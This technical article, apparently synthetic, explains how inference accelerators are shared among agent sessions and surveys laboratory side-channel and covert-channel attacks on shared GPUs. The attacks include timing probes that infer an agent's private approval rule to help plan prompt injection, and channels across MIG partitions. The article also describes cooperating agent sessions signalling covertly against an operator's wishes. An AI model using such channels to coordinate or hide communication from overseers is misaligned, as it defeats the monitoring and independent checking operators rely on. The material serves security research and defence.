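# Isolation between AI agent sessions that share one inference accelerator

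## How one accelerator serves many agent sessions

Isolation between AI agent sessions is the extent to which one agent's run stays hidden from, and unaffected by, other runs on the same hardware. It is a concern because companies that serve language models usually run many sessions on one accelerator rather than giving each agent its own. An accelerator is a chip that performs the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation, such as an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). The sessions on a chip may all belong to one firm or to several tenants, meaning users, accounts or organisations whose sessions should stay apart.

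An agent session is one run of an agent, with its own context, tool calls and outputs. The model processes the context, the text of the session so far, and generates an action such as a shell command. Another program carries out the action and appends the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a coding agent whose model runs on a GPU server while its commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on a separate machine. The accelerator therefore works on a session only in bursts, while the model is running.

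A serving engine is the software between the agent and the accelerator. It queues requests, combines them and runs them on the accelerator. vLLM and SGLang are widely used examples. On each pass through its loop, the agent sends the engine a request containing the accumulated context and the last tool's output.

### Why a session does not get its own chip

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, in every layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. The engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

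*LLMs in Cloud*, a survey by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), explains that arithmetic limits prefill, while the rate at which memory delivers data limits decode. *All About Transformer Inference*, in the online guide How To Scale Your Model, derives the difference from a single matrix multiplication. Multiplying a batch of B tokens, each a list of D numbers, by a weight matrix of D by F numbers takes 2BDF operations. With two-byte numbers, the chip must move 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes, and nearly all of that is the weights, 2DF, because D and F are far larger than B. The chip therefore performs about B operations for each byte it moves. Each second, a TPU v5e can do 1.97 × 10^14 operations and read 8.2 × 10^11 bytes, or 240 operations per byte.

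So a prompt longer than 240 tokens keeps the arithmetic units busy on its own. A lone session in decode processes one token at a time and uses roughly 1/240 of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Memory also limits its speed, because the chip must read the model's weights for each token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the time an H100 GPU needs to read its full 80 GB of memory at about 24 milliseconds, which limits a model of that size to about 42 tokens a second.

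Adding a second session to the same pass is cheap, because one reading of the weights serves both. The guide gives a lower bound on the time a decode pass takes:

step time ≥ (number of sessions × KV cache per session + size of the weights) / memory bandwidth

For a 13-billion-parameter model with a compact cache, on eight TPU v5e chips, the guide calculates a theoretical maximum of 240 tokens a second for one session and 3,757 for 64 sessions together. The step lengthens from 4.2 to 17 milliseconds, so each session runs at about a quarter of the speed it would have alone, but the chips generate almost sixteen times as many tokens per second in total. The gains level off because sessions share the weights but each adds its own KV cache, which the chip must read at every step. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found through GPU-level measurement that memory bandwidth remains the bottleneck even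 in large batches, contrary to the usual explanation that arithmetic becomes the limit.

Chang and colleagues examined a day of production traffic from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions, and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running either the model or a tool. A chip reserved for that session would be idle at least 80% of the time.

### Mixing sessions in one engine step

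The first way to share an accelerator is continuous batching, which happens inside the serving engine. The engine works in steps, and each step is one forward pass of the model over a batch of work from several sessions. Sessions join and leave the batch between steps, so a short answer does not have to wait for a long one to finish.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten engines and found that all of them schedule in steps and, by default, admit waiting requests in order of arrival. Most cap the tokens in one step at a fixed budget, with defaults from 768 to 16,384. In Sun and Xiao's description, requests already running get first claim on this budget. A request in decode uses one token, and a request with an unfinished prompt uses as many as remain in that prompt. The engine then admits new requests and gives each as many tokens as it needs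 until the budget runs out. At most one prompt is split, and its remainder gets priority over new requests in the next step.

Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens. Session A is already generating its answer. Session B arrives with a 3,000-token prompt, and session C arrives just after with a 500-token prompt.

| Step | A (writing) | B (3,000-token prompt) | C (500-token prompt) | Tokens in the step |
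|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,047 | 0 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 1 | 953 | 500 | 1,454 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

B and C receive their first output tokens at the end of step 2. Without B, C would have received its first token one step sooner. A receives a token in every step, but its first two come slowly because no session gets its token until the whole step finishes, and a step with 2,048 tokens takes much longer than a step with three.

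Engines spread this burden differently. vLLM mixes prefill and decode in one step, as in the table. SGLang runs them separately, and on the GPU that Sun and Xiao used, it put up to 4,096 prompt tokens in a prefill batch, so it would process B's and C's prompts together while A produced nothing. Changing the token budget also moves delay from some sessions to others. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, a small budget such as 2,048 gives steadier output to sessions that are already generating, while a larger one gets new sessions their first token sooner.

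### How large a KV cache is, and who may reuse it

Memory limits how many sessions fit in a batch. The size of a KV cache is

2 × bytes per number × head dimension × KV heads × layers × tokens,

where the leading 2 counts the key and the value, and a KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer. For a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and two-byte numbers, one token takes 2 × 2 × 128 × 8 × 80 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A session of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 GB. Five such sessions would overfill an 80 GB GPU with no room left for the model itself. Operators usually spread a model of this size over several chips, each with a slice of the weights, and the sessions then share all of those chips at once.

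When the cache memory runs out, vLLM preempts a request by freeing its cache, then recomputes that cache once there is space. The preempted session stalls because other sessions' caches grew.

If a new request begins with text the engine has already processed, the engine can reuse that text's keys and values from the cache instead of computing them again. This is called a cache hit. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's label. A match must therefore start at the first token and end at a block boundary. For example, if two prompts share their first 2,119 tokens, the engine can reuse 132 full blocks but must recompute the last seven shared tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that, with a shared prefix of that length and a small model on an NVIDIA A100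 GPU, the first output token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

By default, the labels depend only on the tokens, so any request with the same opening text can reuse the cached blocks, whichever tenant sent that text first. An operator can prevent this with a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's label and so changes every label after it. Addagada describes a cache that all tenants share, which matches the engines' default, but Sun and Xiao report that commercial services restrict reuse to one organisation, workspace or account. Providers say they keep the blocks for about five minutes to 24 hours.

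A cache hit also changes the schedule for other sessions. If the first 2,000 tokens of B's prompt are already in the cache, B needs only 1,000 tokens of the budget. The first step then holds 1 + 1,000 + 500 = 1,501 tokens, and C gets its first token one step earlier. C's timing changes because of what someone sent earlier, even though C's own prompt is the same.

### Taking turns between programs

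An operator may also run several programs on one GPU, such as two engines with different models. The GPU's driver and hardware then divide its use among the programs. By default they use time slicing, which gives each program the whole chip in turn for a short period.

Every program that uses an NVIDIA GPU first creates a context, which holds its memory allocations, address space and other resources on the chip. The program then submits work to queues called streams. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how this work is scheduled. The driver gathers the tasks into a time slice group and adds the group to a run list. The hardware scheduler activates each group on the list in turn and sends its commands to the processors for one time slice. Only one context is active during a slice. According to NVIDIA's documentation, too, work from different contexts cannot run on the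 compute engine at the same time, which can leave the GPU underused when one program's work does not fill it.

Separate address spaces keep one program from directly reading another's data, but both programs still use the same physical memory and the same L2 cache, the fast store between the processors and main memory. NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how it sets the length of each time slice, so Kim and colleagues had to infer an upper limit by timing an empty loop while other programs ran.

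### Dividing the chip in space

With NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), several programs run on the GPU at the same time. A server process owns the scheduling resources, and the programs connect to it as clients. On Volta and later GPUs, each client has its own address space and submits work directly to the hardware. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, an operator can limit a client to a percentage of the processors, but this doesn't reserve any processors for that client, so work from two clients may still land on the same one. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* describes a newer, optional interface with weighted time slicing and memory partitioning.

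Under MPS, a fatal fault can affect clients that share no GPU with the client that caused it. In NVIDIA's example, client A runs on GPU 0, B on GPUs 0 and 1, C on GPU 1 and D on GPU 2. If A causes a fatal fault, the system reports it to A, B and C without identifying which client caused it, and all three have to exit before the server accepts new work. The fault reaches C because B shares a GPU with each of them. By default, MPS serves one operating-system user at a time. An operator can lift that restriction, but NVIDIA advises doing so only where isolation between users does not matter.

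Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) goes further and splits the hardware. In the example in NVIDIA's guide, MIG divides the memory of a 40 GB A100 into eight 5 GB slices, each with its share of cache and bandwidth, and divides the processors into seven slices. An operator combines these into GPU instances from a fixed set of combinations. The smallest instance has one slice of each kind, and a mid-sized one has four memory slices and three processor slices. A GPU instance may contain several compute instances, which have their own processors but share the GPU instance's memory. NVIDIA says that each GPU instance has its own crossbar ports, cache banks, memory controllers and address buses, and that one client cannot affect the work or scheduling of another. Researchers have since attacked this isolation in the laboratory.

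Time slicing, MPS and MIG separate programs, but a serving engine runs on the GPU as a single program, so they don't separate the agent sessions inside it. Those sessions share one address space, and according to NVIDIA's guide, an error in one stream of work affects the whole process. The engine itself keeps two sessions in the same batch apart by tracking which cache block belongs to which request.

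Each tenant can have its own engine in a separate MIG instance if the model is small. But every engine needs its own copy of the weights, and a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than the 20 GB in half of that A100. The 50,000-token session worked out above would fill most of such a half by itself. The 80 GB version has slices twice as large but still allows at most seven instances. For large models and long sessions, most of the sharing therefore has to happen inside the engine, where the hardware's partitions do not isolate sessions from each other.

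### What agents change

First, agent sessions have long contexts. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Idleness is Relative*, analysed more than 11,000 recorded coding-agent sessions and found median contexts of 98,000 to 124,000 tokens. With the 80-layer model above, the cache for a typical session would take up 32 to 41 GB. In one production session traced by Chang and colleagues, the model had 166,721 tokens of context at the 261st step and wrote 151 tokens. A session's cache grows with each step unless the context is deliberately summarised. *CacheWise* (2026) concludes that the combined caches of several long coding sessions are likely to exceed the accelerator's memory.

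*CacheWise* also shows that most requests in a coding session are triggered by a tool finishing, and few by a person typing. Xia and colleagues found that 44% to 72% of the gaps between requests, depending on the dataset, lasted two seconds or less, but the rest made up 99% of the waiting time. The longer gaps include waits for test suites, for subagents (helper agents that the first agent starts) and for a person to approve an action. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) puts waits for approval at minutes to hours.

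While a session waits, the engine has three options for its 40 GB of cache. It can keep the cache on the GPU, which leaves less memory for sessions that have work to do. It can move the cache to the server's ordinary memory and bring it back later, which is wasteful if the pause is shorter than the transfer. Or it can drop the cache and repeat the prefill. The usual rule is to drop the cache that has gone unused longest, but this can choose badly. A session a few seconds into a short tool call has been idle longer than one that has just begun a long wait, so its cache would be dropped first even though it will be needed sooner.

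Researchers have proposed several better rules. *Continuum* (2025) keeps the cache on the GPU for a set time after each tool call begins. Xia and colleagues rank sessions by the share of recent time they spent in tool calls. They keep the caches of the sessions with the lowest shares on the GPU, move those of the next group to ordinary memory and drop the rest. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) argues that a call's length cannot be known before it starts, and has running tools report their progress to the engine.

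These proposals are meant to improve efficiency, but they also affect isolation. With them, how fast a session resumes depends on what other sessions did while it was paused. Its stored state may also pass through a second memory that other sessions use. Discarding the state of paused sessions is expensive, though. In the deployment that Chang and colleagues studied, the cache expired after five minutes, most idle intervals lasted between one and ten minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost their cache at least once. They estimate that the resulting recomputation made up 31.5% of total cost.

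Agent sessions of the same application can also start with much of the same text. In the production session that Chang and colleagues trace, the system prompt (the standing instructions, tool descriptions and similar text) made up 99.7% of the input at the first step. Reusing the computation for this shared opening can therefore save a lot of work, and the opening is also the least private part of the context. Later, the context fills with tool results that belong to only one session.

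### What isolation should protect, and against whom

Isolation has to protect four properties. Secrecy means that a session reveals nothing to other sessions about what it reads, writes or does. This includes the text itself and also facts such as whether someone recently sent a particular document, which may be sensitive too.

Correctness of outputs means that a session gets the answer the model would have given if it had run that session alone, from the session's own context. A wrong cache block or a flipped bit in memory would violate this. Rounding in computer arithmetic can cause a milder violation, because it can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Sun and Xiao list "batch-invariant" routines, whose results do not vary in this way, among the special conditions for hiding shared work perfectly.

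Protecting a session's speed means keeping the slowdown caused by its neighbours within a stated limit. Some effect is unavoidable because the time each step takes depends on the caches of all the sessions in the batch. Chang and colleagues measured a 38% increase in the time per token for a short request when one long request joined its batch.

The fourth property, independence, applies to sessions as a group. An operator may have one agent do a job and another check it, relying on the two not to go wrong at the same time. If both run in one engine, a single fault can stop or corrupt both, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. Independence also fails if the two agents can pass each other signals that the operator does not know about.

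A hostile tenant or an accidental fault in software or hardware might break these properties. Sun and Xiao assume an attacker who has only a few ordinary accounts, stays within their rate limits, and sees only the timing, content and billing of their own requests. Among accidental faults, Noor and colleagues regard silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, as unavoidable in large clusters. One fault can damage several properties at once. For example, if an engine gave a session the wrong cache block, the session would receive a false answer and perhaps someone else's data.

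The third source is a set of sessions that cooperate with each other against the operator's wishes. A hostile tenant can use a side channel, which is an unintended signal, such as timing, that reveals information about a session that isn't cooperating with it. Cooperating sessions can use unintended signals to communicate with each other, and a signal used this way is called a covert channel.

The three sessions in the table can illustrate both side channels and covert channels. If C notices that its first token came a step early and infers that B's prompt was already in the cache, C has used a side channel, which is limited to what B's ordinary work reveals. In a covert channel, B and C cooperate. They might agree beforehand that a long prompt from B stands for 1 and a short one for 0, so that C can read the message from its own delays without any cached text or direct communication. A covert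 channel is harder to close because B can choose prompts that make the difference in delay as large as possible. If the operator adds random delays, B can repeat each digit until C has it, though this slows the message.

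## Laboratory attacks on accelerators shared by time slicing

Time slicing is the simplest way to run several programs on one GPU. According to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, it needs no special hardware and suits programs that use the GPU lightly, such as inference services, but it isolates neither memory nor computation. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* also warns that programs sharing a GPU this way have no memory or fault isolation from each other. Researchers have tested in the laboratory what a hostile program can learn when it shares a GPU with its victim. In all of their attacks, the attacker runs its own code on the victim's chip.

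### How a neighbour's turn shows up in a program's own timing

A program on a time-sliced GPU can measure how long its own work takes, including time spent waiting for its next turn. Kim and colleagues presented TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, an attack that uses this delay, at USENIX Security 2026. They found that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on all three GPUs they tested. It ends sooner if the program has less work to do.

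Suppose a turn lasts at most 2 milliseconds and the attacker's program needs 2.5 milliseconds of computing. The program needs two turns, and one of the victim's turns falls between them. If the victim's turn lasts 0.5 milliseconds, the attacker measures about 3.2 milliseconds: 2.5 for its own work, 0.5 for the victim's and 0.2 of overhead. If the victim's turn lasts 1.5 milliseconds, the attacker measures about 4.2. Thousands of repetitions produce a record of how long the victim used the chip each time. The record is less clear when the victim's tasks run longer than 2 milliseconds, because the GPU splits them over two turns and the attacker may measure either part.

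Earlier attacks needed more access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes Leaky DNN, a 2020 attack that inferred the layers of a neural network from the effects of switching between programs. Leaky DNN read the GPU's performance counters, which tally hardware events. NVIDIA had already restricted these counters to privileged users, but the attackers got around the restriction by installing an older driver. Kim and colleagues use only timing functions that any program can call. Their program only runs an empty loop, so it barely uses the caches or memory. Dividing the cache between programs therefore doesn't stop the attack, and a detector that looks for unusual cache activity has little to detect.

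### Identifying models and websites

The record contains none of the victim's data, but its pattern depends on the victim's work. For example, a network with more layers produces a longer repeating pattern as it trains. Kim and colleagues trained 20 image-recognition models on GPUs from three generations, an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090, and taught a classifier to match the patterns to the models. On new recordings, the classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.40%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each model's runs that the classifier finds. The score was 94.00% when the victim trained on images that the attacker had never used.

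The same method identified which of 200 popular websites a Chrome browser was loading, with an average accuracy of 92.84%. Half of these recordings came from GPUs with MPS switched on, but MPS did not hinder the attack. It works only for programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform. The browser used a graphics interface, so the browser and the attacker still took turns on the GPU. When both programs used CUDA under MPS, the time-slicing signal disappeared.

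Other programs on the chip made the attack less accurate. Kim and colleagues repeated the model test on the RTX 4090 while running one to three copies of a background program. The average score was 85.87% when the same number of copies ran during the attack as during the attacker's preparation. It fell to 67.67% when the numbers differed, and to 50.16% in the worst case, with one copy running during preparation and three during the attack. Even the worst score was about ten times that of a random guess. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use standard monitoring tools to estimate how busy the GPU is and adapt, but they did not test this.

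These scores also depend on the victim running something from a known list. A real attacker would have to recognise models and sites outside the list as unfamiliar, which is harder. Training also gives an attacker repeated chances because it repeats the same computation many times, whereas a language model answering requests is less regular.

### Inferring an agent's approval setting

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted the same timing probe to a language model that chooses an agent's actions. Some agents ask a person before taking a consequential action, such as deleting files or sending data to an outsider, while others act without asking. An operator who sets this rule in the system prompt can keep it private. Knowing the rule would help someone plan a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read, because an agent that acts without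 asking is an easier target.

The researchers wrote two versions of the rule with the same number of tokens. One told the model to ask before executing consequential actions, and the other reversed the order. The system processed the rule and stored it in the KV cache before the measurement began, so the model processed only the task text during the measurement. That text was the same for both versions, so a consistent difference in timing would have to come from the rule's influence on how the model processed it.

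The victim and attacker ran as separate programs on an A100 GPU. Operators can use time slicing within a MIG partition as well as on a whole chip, and in the main study the two programs shared one partition. The attacker first timed the model on the given task under each setting, then timed the victim and chose the setting whose profile was closer to the victim's.

The study covered 120 groups of scenarios in six kinds of operation, including deletion, disclosure and the use of credentials. Fu and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and committed their predictions before looking at the right answers. In their primary test, on actions that nobody had approved, the attack reached 94.17% balanced accuracy (95% interval 90.42% to 97.50%). Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each setting, so guessing would give 50%. When they added tasks with other authorisation conditions, such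 as an approval that was later revoked, the attack was right in 1,093 of 1,200 decisions.

The two settings often lead to the same decision. For instance, under either rule the agent may execute an action that a person has already approved. The attack identified the setting 88.82% of the time on tasks where the model's output was the same under both settings, and 91.98% of the time where the decisions differed. The timing therefore revealed a rule that someone could not have worked out by reading the agent's answer.

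### Why the choice of experts carries the signal

The model in these tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The choice depends on the model's internal representation of the token, which depends on the text before it, including the cached rule. The same task can therefore activate different experts under different rules.

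This affects timing because the software that ran the model executed each selected expert as a separate piece of GPU work, so using more distinct experts took longer. In an earlier test, Fu and colleagues compared the two settings on 24 tasks, and the setting that activated more distinct experts was slower on every task. Requests under the cautious rule finished about 83 milliseconds sooner on average. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not change the routing while holding everything else constant.

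In a separate experiment that did not use the GPU, the researchers recorded which experts another model, gpt-oss-120b, chose when its prompt contained either a confirmation rule or a neutral instruction of equal length. They then replayed a summary of those choices as memory traffic on a reprogrammable chip, keeping the total traffic the same and varying only its distribution over time. An observer sharing the memory path identified the instruction 80.56% of the time, but did no better than chance when the traffic was spread evenly. The pattern of expert choices therefore carries information about the rule even when total traffic is constant. The replay cannot show how much of that information a GPU would leak, because the researchers controlled how the choices became traffic.

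### What the attacker needed to know

The 94.17% accuracy depends on an attacker that knew both candidate rules, the exact task, the order of the requests and which requests belonged to the same deployment. The attacker had also profiled both settings for that task on the same GPU, and it averaged two requests before deciding. The victim handled one request at a time, and no third tenant used the partition. Kim and colleagues' results with background programs suggest that a third tenant could lower the accuracy considerably, but nobody has measured this for the approval-setting attack.

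Probing also slowed the victim severely. At the rate used in the main study, the victim's median latency rose from 2,504 to 7,466 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues measured the trade-off by changing the pause between probes:

| Pause between probes | Balanced accuracy | Victim's median latency |
|---|---|---|
| No probing | no prediction | 2,504 ms |
| 5 ms | 62.50% | 3,790 ms |
| 1 ms | 93.75% | 7,466 ms |
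| No pause | 95.83% | 11,846 ms |

With a five-millisecond pause, the attack was only slightly better than guessing, and the victim still took about 50% longer. An operator who tracks latency would probably notice a threefold rise. But any busy program on a time-sliced accelerator slows the others, so the slowdown alone would not identify an attack.

The researchers measured only whether the attacker could learn the setting, not whether a prompt injection succeeds more often when the attacker knows it.

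### Remedies for the timing leak

Kim and colleagues propose giving every program turns of equal length, so that an attacker has nothing to measure. They suggest doing this with NVIDIA's time-slicing tool for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across servers. NVIDIA says that the GPU gives all processes an equal share of time, but this does not guarantee turns of a fixed length. The tool has not been tested against the attack. NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues, after they reported their findings, that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU by using MIG or its confidential computing features. Fu and colleagues' results support the advice to use MIG, since their probe detected no activity from a neighbouring MIG partition.

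Fu and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was padding, which adds dummy work so that every time slot looks equally busy. On a reprogrammable board that replayed the expert choices, an observer who averaged power measurements over five requests identified the instruction 87.50% of the time without padding and 52.78% of the time with it. Padding more than doubled the board's active cycles. They did not test it against the GPU timing attack, so its effectiveness and overhead there are unknown.

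The second remedy took the rule out of the prompt. The model always proposed to execute the action, and a separate trusted program, the broker, then applied the operator's rule. On the GPU, this reduced the attack's balanced accuracy from 95.83% to 37.50%, counting cases where the classifier gave no answer as errors. Among the cases it classified, it was right 47.37% of the time. All 48 final decisions still followed the rule.

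The broker would probably work against other classifiers too, because the model receives exactly the same input under both settings, so the rule cannot affect its computation. But the researchers gave the broker the type of action in each task and whether anyone had authorised it. In ordinary use, an agent may run an arbitrary shell command, and another component would have to determine what the command does before the broker could apply the rule. The broker's own activity could also leak the setting, which the experiment did not measure.

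### LeftoverLocals and data left in local memory

An older attack recovered a model's output. *LeftoverLocals*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 16 January 2024, describes a flaw in how several GPUs handled their local memory. This is a small, fast store inside each compute unit, where programs keep pieces of the matrices they are multiplying. On the affected chips, nothing reliably cleared this memory between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left.

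The researchers demonstrated this on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has about 5 MB of local memory. By reading that memory repeatedly while a 7-billion-parameter model answered a single query, the attacker could collect about 181 MB. The most revealing data was a list of numbers, about 4 KB in size, that the model multiplies by the weights of its last layer to choose each token. The whole list fits in local memory, and someone who has both the list and the weights can repeat the multiplication to obtain the token. The weights are too large to capture this way, but Trail of Bits reasoned that an attacker could identify a publicly available model from the captured fragments and then download its weights.

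The stolen text was easy to read despite some repeated, missing and incorrect words. The demonstration required changing the victim's software. The researchers replaced its routine for the final multiplication with one they considered more typical of optimised GPU code, because the original used local memory differently. They also used local memory as a covert channel between two cooperating programs.

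Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the flaw in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. Trail of Bits found no leak in the Intel GPUs it tested, and NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were unaffected. CERT/CC, which coordinated disclosure with the vendors from September 2023, also recorded that the tests did not find the flaw on NVIDIA devices. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks in NVIDIA GPUs, which may explain why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

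Imagination released a fix in December 2023. By the time of disclosure, Qualcomm had patched some devices and Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 was still vulnerable when tested in the month of disclosure. AMD began releasing its fix in May 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that an administrator can switch on to stop programs from running on the GPU in parallel and to clear its registers, another small store, between programs. AMD expects the mode to reduce performance where several programs would otherwise run at once. AMD uses the same mode against a related leak from registers, and according to its *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, it was still updating the list of fixed products in February 2026.

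Clearing the memory works only if no other program can run before the wipe. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already wiped local memory after each piece of work, but it queued the wipe as a separate task, so an attacker's program could run between the victim's work and the wipe. Trail of Bits concluded that the chip has to treat the work and the wipe as one uninterrupted operation.

At about the same time, *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, described a similar risk in neural processing units, which are chips built specifically for AI. These chips hold model data in an internal memory called a scratchpad. Encrypting the main memory does not protect that data, because it stays unencrypted inside the chip.

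Trail of Bits thought many cloud services were probably safe because providers rarely shared a GPU between customers in a vulnerable way, but it could not confirm this. It observed the flaw on multi-user Linux servers, including between Docker containers, which package programs separately on one machine.

### Why the results do not transfer to a single engine

In all of these attacks, the attacker runs its own code on the GPU. A customer of a hosted language model normally cannot do this, because the customer sends text and the provider's engine decides what runs on the chip. *Mirage* (2026) explains that a customer who receives a streamed answer can time the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones. These measurements are much coarser than those of a program that times its own turns on the GPU.

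Sessions inside one engine also do not take the separate turns that TIMESLICE-SANDWICH measures, because the GPU treats the engine as a single program. The lack of separate turns would explain why the signal disappeared under MPS when both programs used CUDA. A customer also cannot get leftover data from local memory unless the engine's own code reads it by mistake and returns it.

The software also matters for the approval-setting attack. Fu and colleagues ran their model with Hugging Face Transformers, which handled the experts one by one. vLLM can combine them into a fixed sequence of operations, and when they profiled it, all 360 decode steps launched the same 216 operations. This suggests a weaker signal with vLLM, but they profiled only decode, whereas their attack observed prefill. The same sequence of operations can also take different amounts of time.

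A 94% success rate between two programs is therefore not an estimate of the risk between two sessions in one engine, nor does it show that such sessions are safe. One session's private instructions might change how long an engine step takes, and none of these experiments tested whether another customer in the batch could learn anything from the timing.

The attacks would apply more directly if an operator let agents run their own GPU programs on the chip that serves the model. An agent asked to speed up GPU code, for example, might need to run such programs. If its sandbox shared the serving GPU by time slicing, the agent would be in the same position as the attacker in these experiments.

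## Laboratory attacks across hardware partitions and neighbouring accelerators

Fu and colleagues' probe detected nothing from a neighbouring MIG partition, but it measured only how long a program waits for its turn on the processors, and programs in different partitions do not take turns. Other researchers have looked for components that partitions still share and built probes for them. Several of these probes work, and one picks up signals from a separate GPU in the same server.

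### What partitions still have in common

MIG divides the processors, cache and memory inside the GPU, but all partitions share the same link to the host (the server's CPU and main memory). In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues found that the GPU divides this link's bandwidth among partitions according to demand, so one partition's transfers can slow another's. They used this effect to send messages between partitions. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues point out that this channel is weak against a language model that fits in GPU memory, because such a model sends little over the link while it answers requests.

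Gu and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on A100-generation GPUs, whose partitions shared a cache of recent address translations. The attack worked only while the victim was loading a model, and NVIDIA says the next generation closes the leak.

The partitions share some software. When tenants run in containers, one GPU driver on the host launches work and manages memory for all partitions.

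### Memory barriers that cross partitions

Gu and colleagues examined the L2 cache, which MIG is supposed to separate completely. On an H100, they confirmed that a program in one partition cannot push another partition's data out of the cache. They then ran a simple counting loop in one partition under NVIDIA's profiler, which counts hardware events. These events include memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones start. The profiler recorded fewer than 1,000 barriers when the neighbouring partition was idle and up to 194,000 when a program there issued them continuously. The counting loop had no use for barriers, so the extra ones came from the neighbouring partition.

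The profiler normally needs special privileges, so the researchers looked for an effect that any program could time. One type of load instruction takes about 0.7% longer while a neighbour keeps launching work. The measurements are steady enough for this difference to show whether the neighbour is doing so.

On the H100, the driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, which is a single piece of GPU work. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 kernels. Kernels run longer in prefill, so launches are further apart than in decode. An attacker can therefore see when decode starts and how long it lasts, and the duration reveals the number of tokens in the answer. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, Gu and colleagues identified the exact length 97.4% of the time. They also used the launch pattern to identify which of 20 models the victim was running,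 with an average F1 score of 94.28%.

Two cooperating programs could use the barriers to send up to 1,570 bits per second. Other tenants' work slowed the channel, but its capacity was still 770 bits per second when two additional programs each launched 3,000 kernels a second.

The length attack assumes that the victim processes one request at a time. In a larger batch, the attacker can see several answers end but cannot tell which request each belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that a batch of one is common in small partitions because people tend to use them for light work. That may be true of a personal model, but a serving engine in a partition will form a batch whenever requests overlap.

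The newer H100 leaks more than the A100 and A30. On the two older GPUs, launching a kernel does not trigger a barrier, so the attacks on language models fail, although programs that deliberately issue barriers can still communicate. Ordinary inference does leak information on the H100, which introduced the version of MIG that NVIDIA designed to support confidential computing. The researchers suggest that a victim could rent a second partition and issue random barriers there, or merge its work into fewer, longer kernels. Merging kernels would take a lot of engineering, especially for software that relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

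### Page-migration counters and the common driver

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, attacked the GH200, which joins an Arm-based CPU and an H100-generation GPU in one module. Programs on this GPU can read the CPU's memory directly over the link between the two chips. Repeated reads over this link are slow, so the hardware counts them, and after 256 reads of a 64 KB page, the driver moves that page into the GPU's own memory.

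The whole GPU has 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and MIG does not divide them. Each counter covers 2 MB of memory. When a set is full, a program that touches a new region takes over a counter from an old one, and the old count is lost. Two programs in different partitions can use this to communicate:

1. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times and stops just short of the threshold.
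2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own pages to take over the counters in that set. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If the page moves to GPU memory, the count survived and the bit is 0. If it stays where it was, the bit is 1.
4. The receiver goes on to a fresh page for the next bit.

In a test with 10,000 random bits, this channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. At the lower speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds.

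A second channel uses delays in the driver, which must handle a request before a page can move and may be busy with work for another partition. The receiver measures the delay by counting how many more reads it can make before the page moves, normally 20 to 30. The sender lengthens the delay by requesting page moves of its own. This channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors but worked in only about half of the runs.

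A classifier using the same delay identified which of 20 small language models a neighbour was running, without the neighbour's cooperation, with an F1 score of up to 93.7%. When the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72%. They could also identify which of 25 CPU benchmark programs a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of up to 89%, even if the neighbour never used the GPU. That could matter to an operator who runs agents' tools on the same server as the model, since most tools are ordinary CPU programs. But each recording lasted 45 seconds, which is longer than many tool calls.

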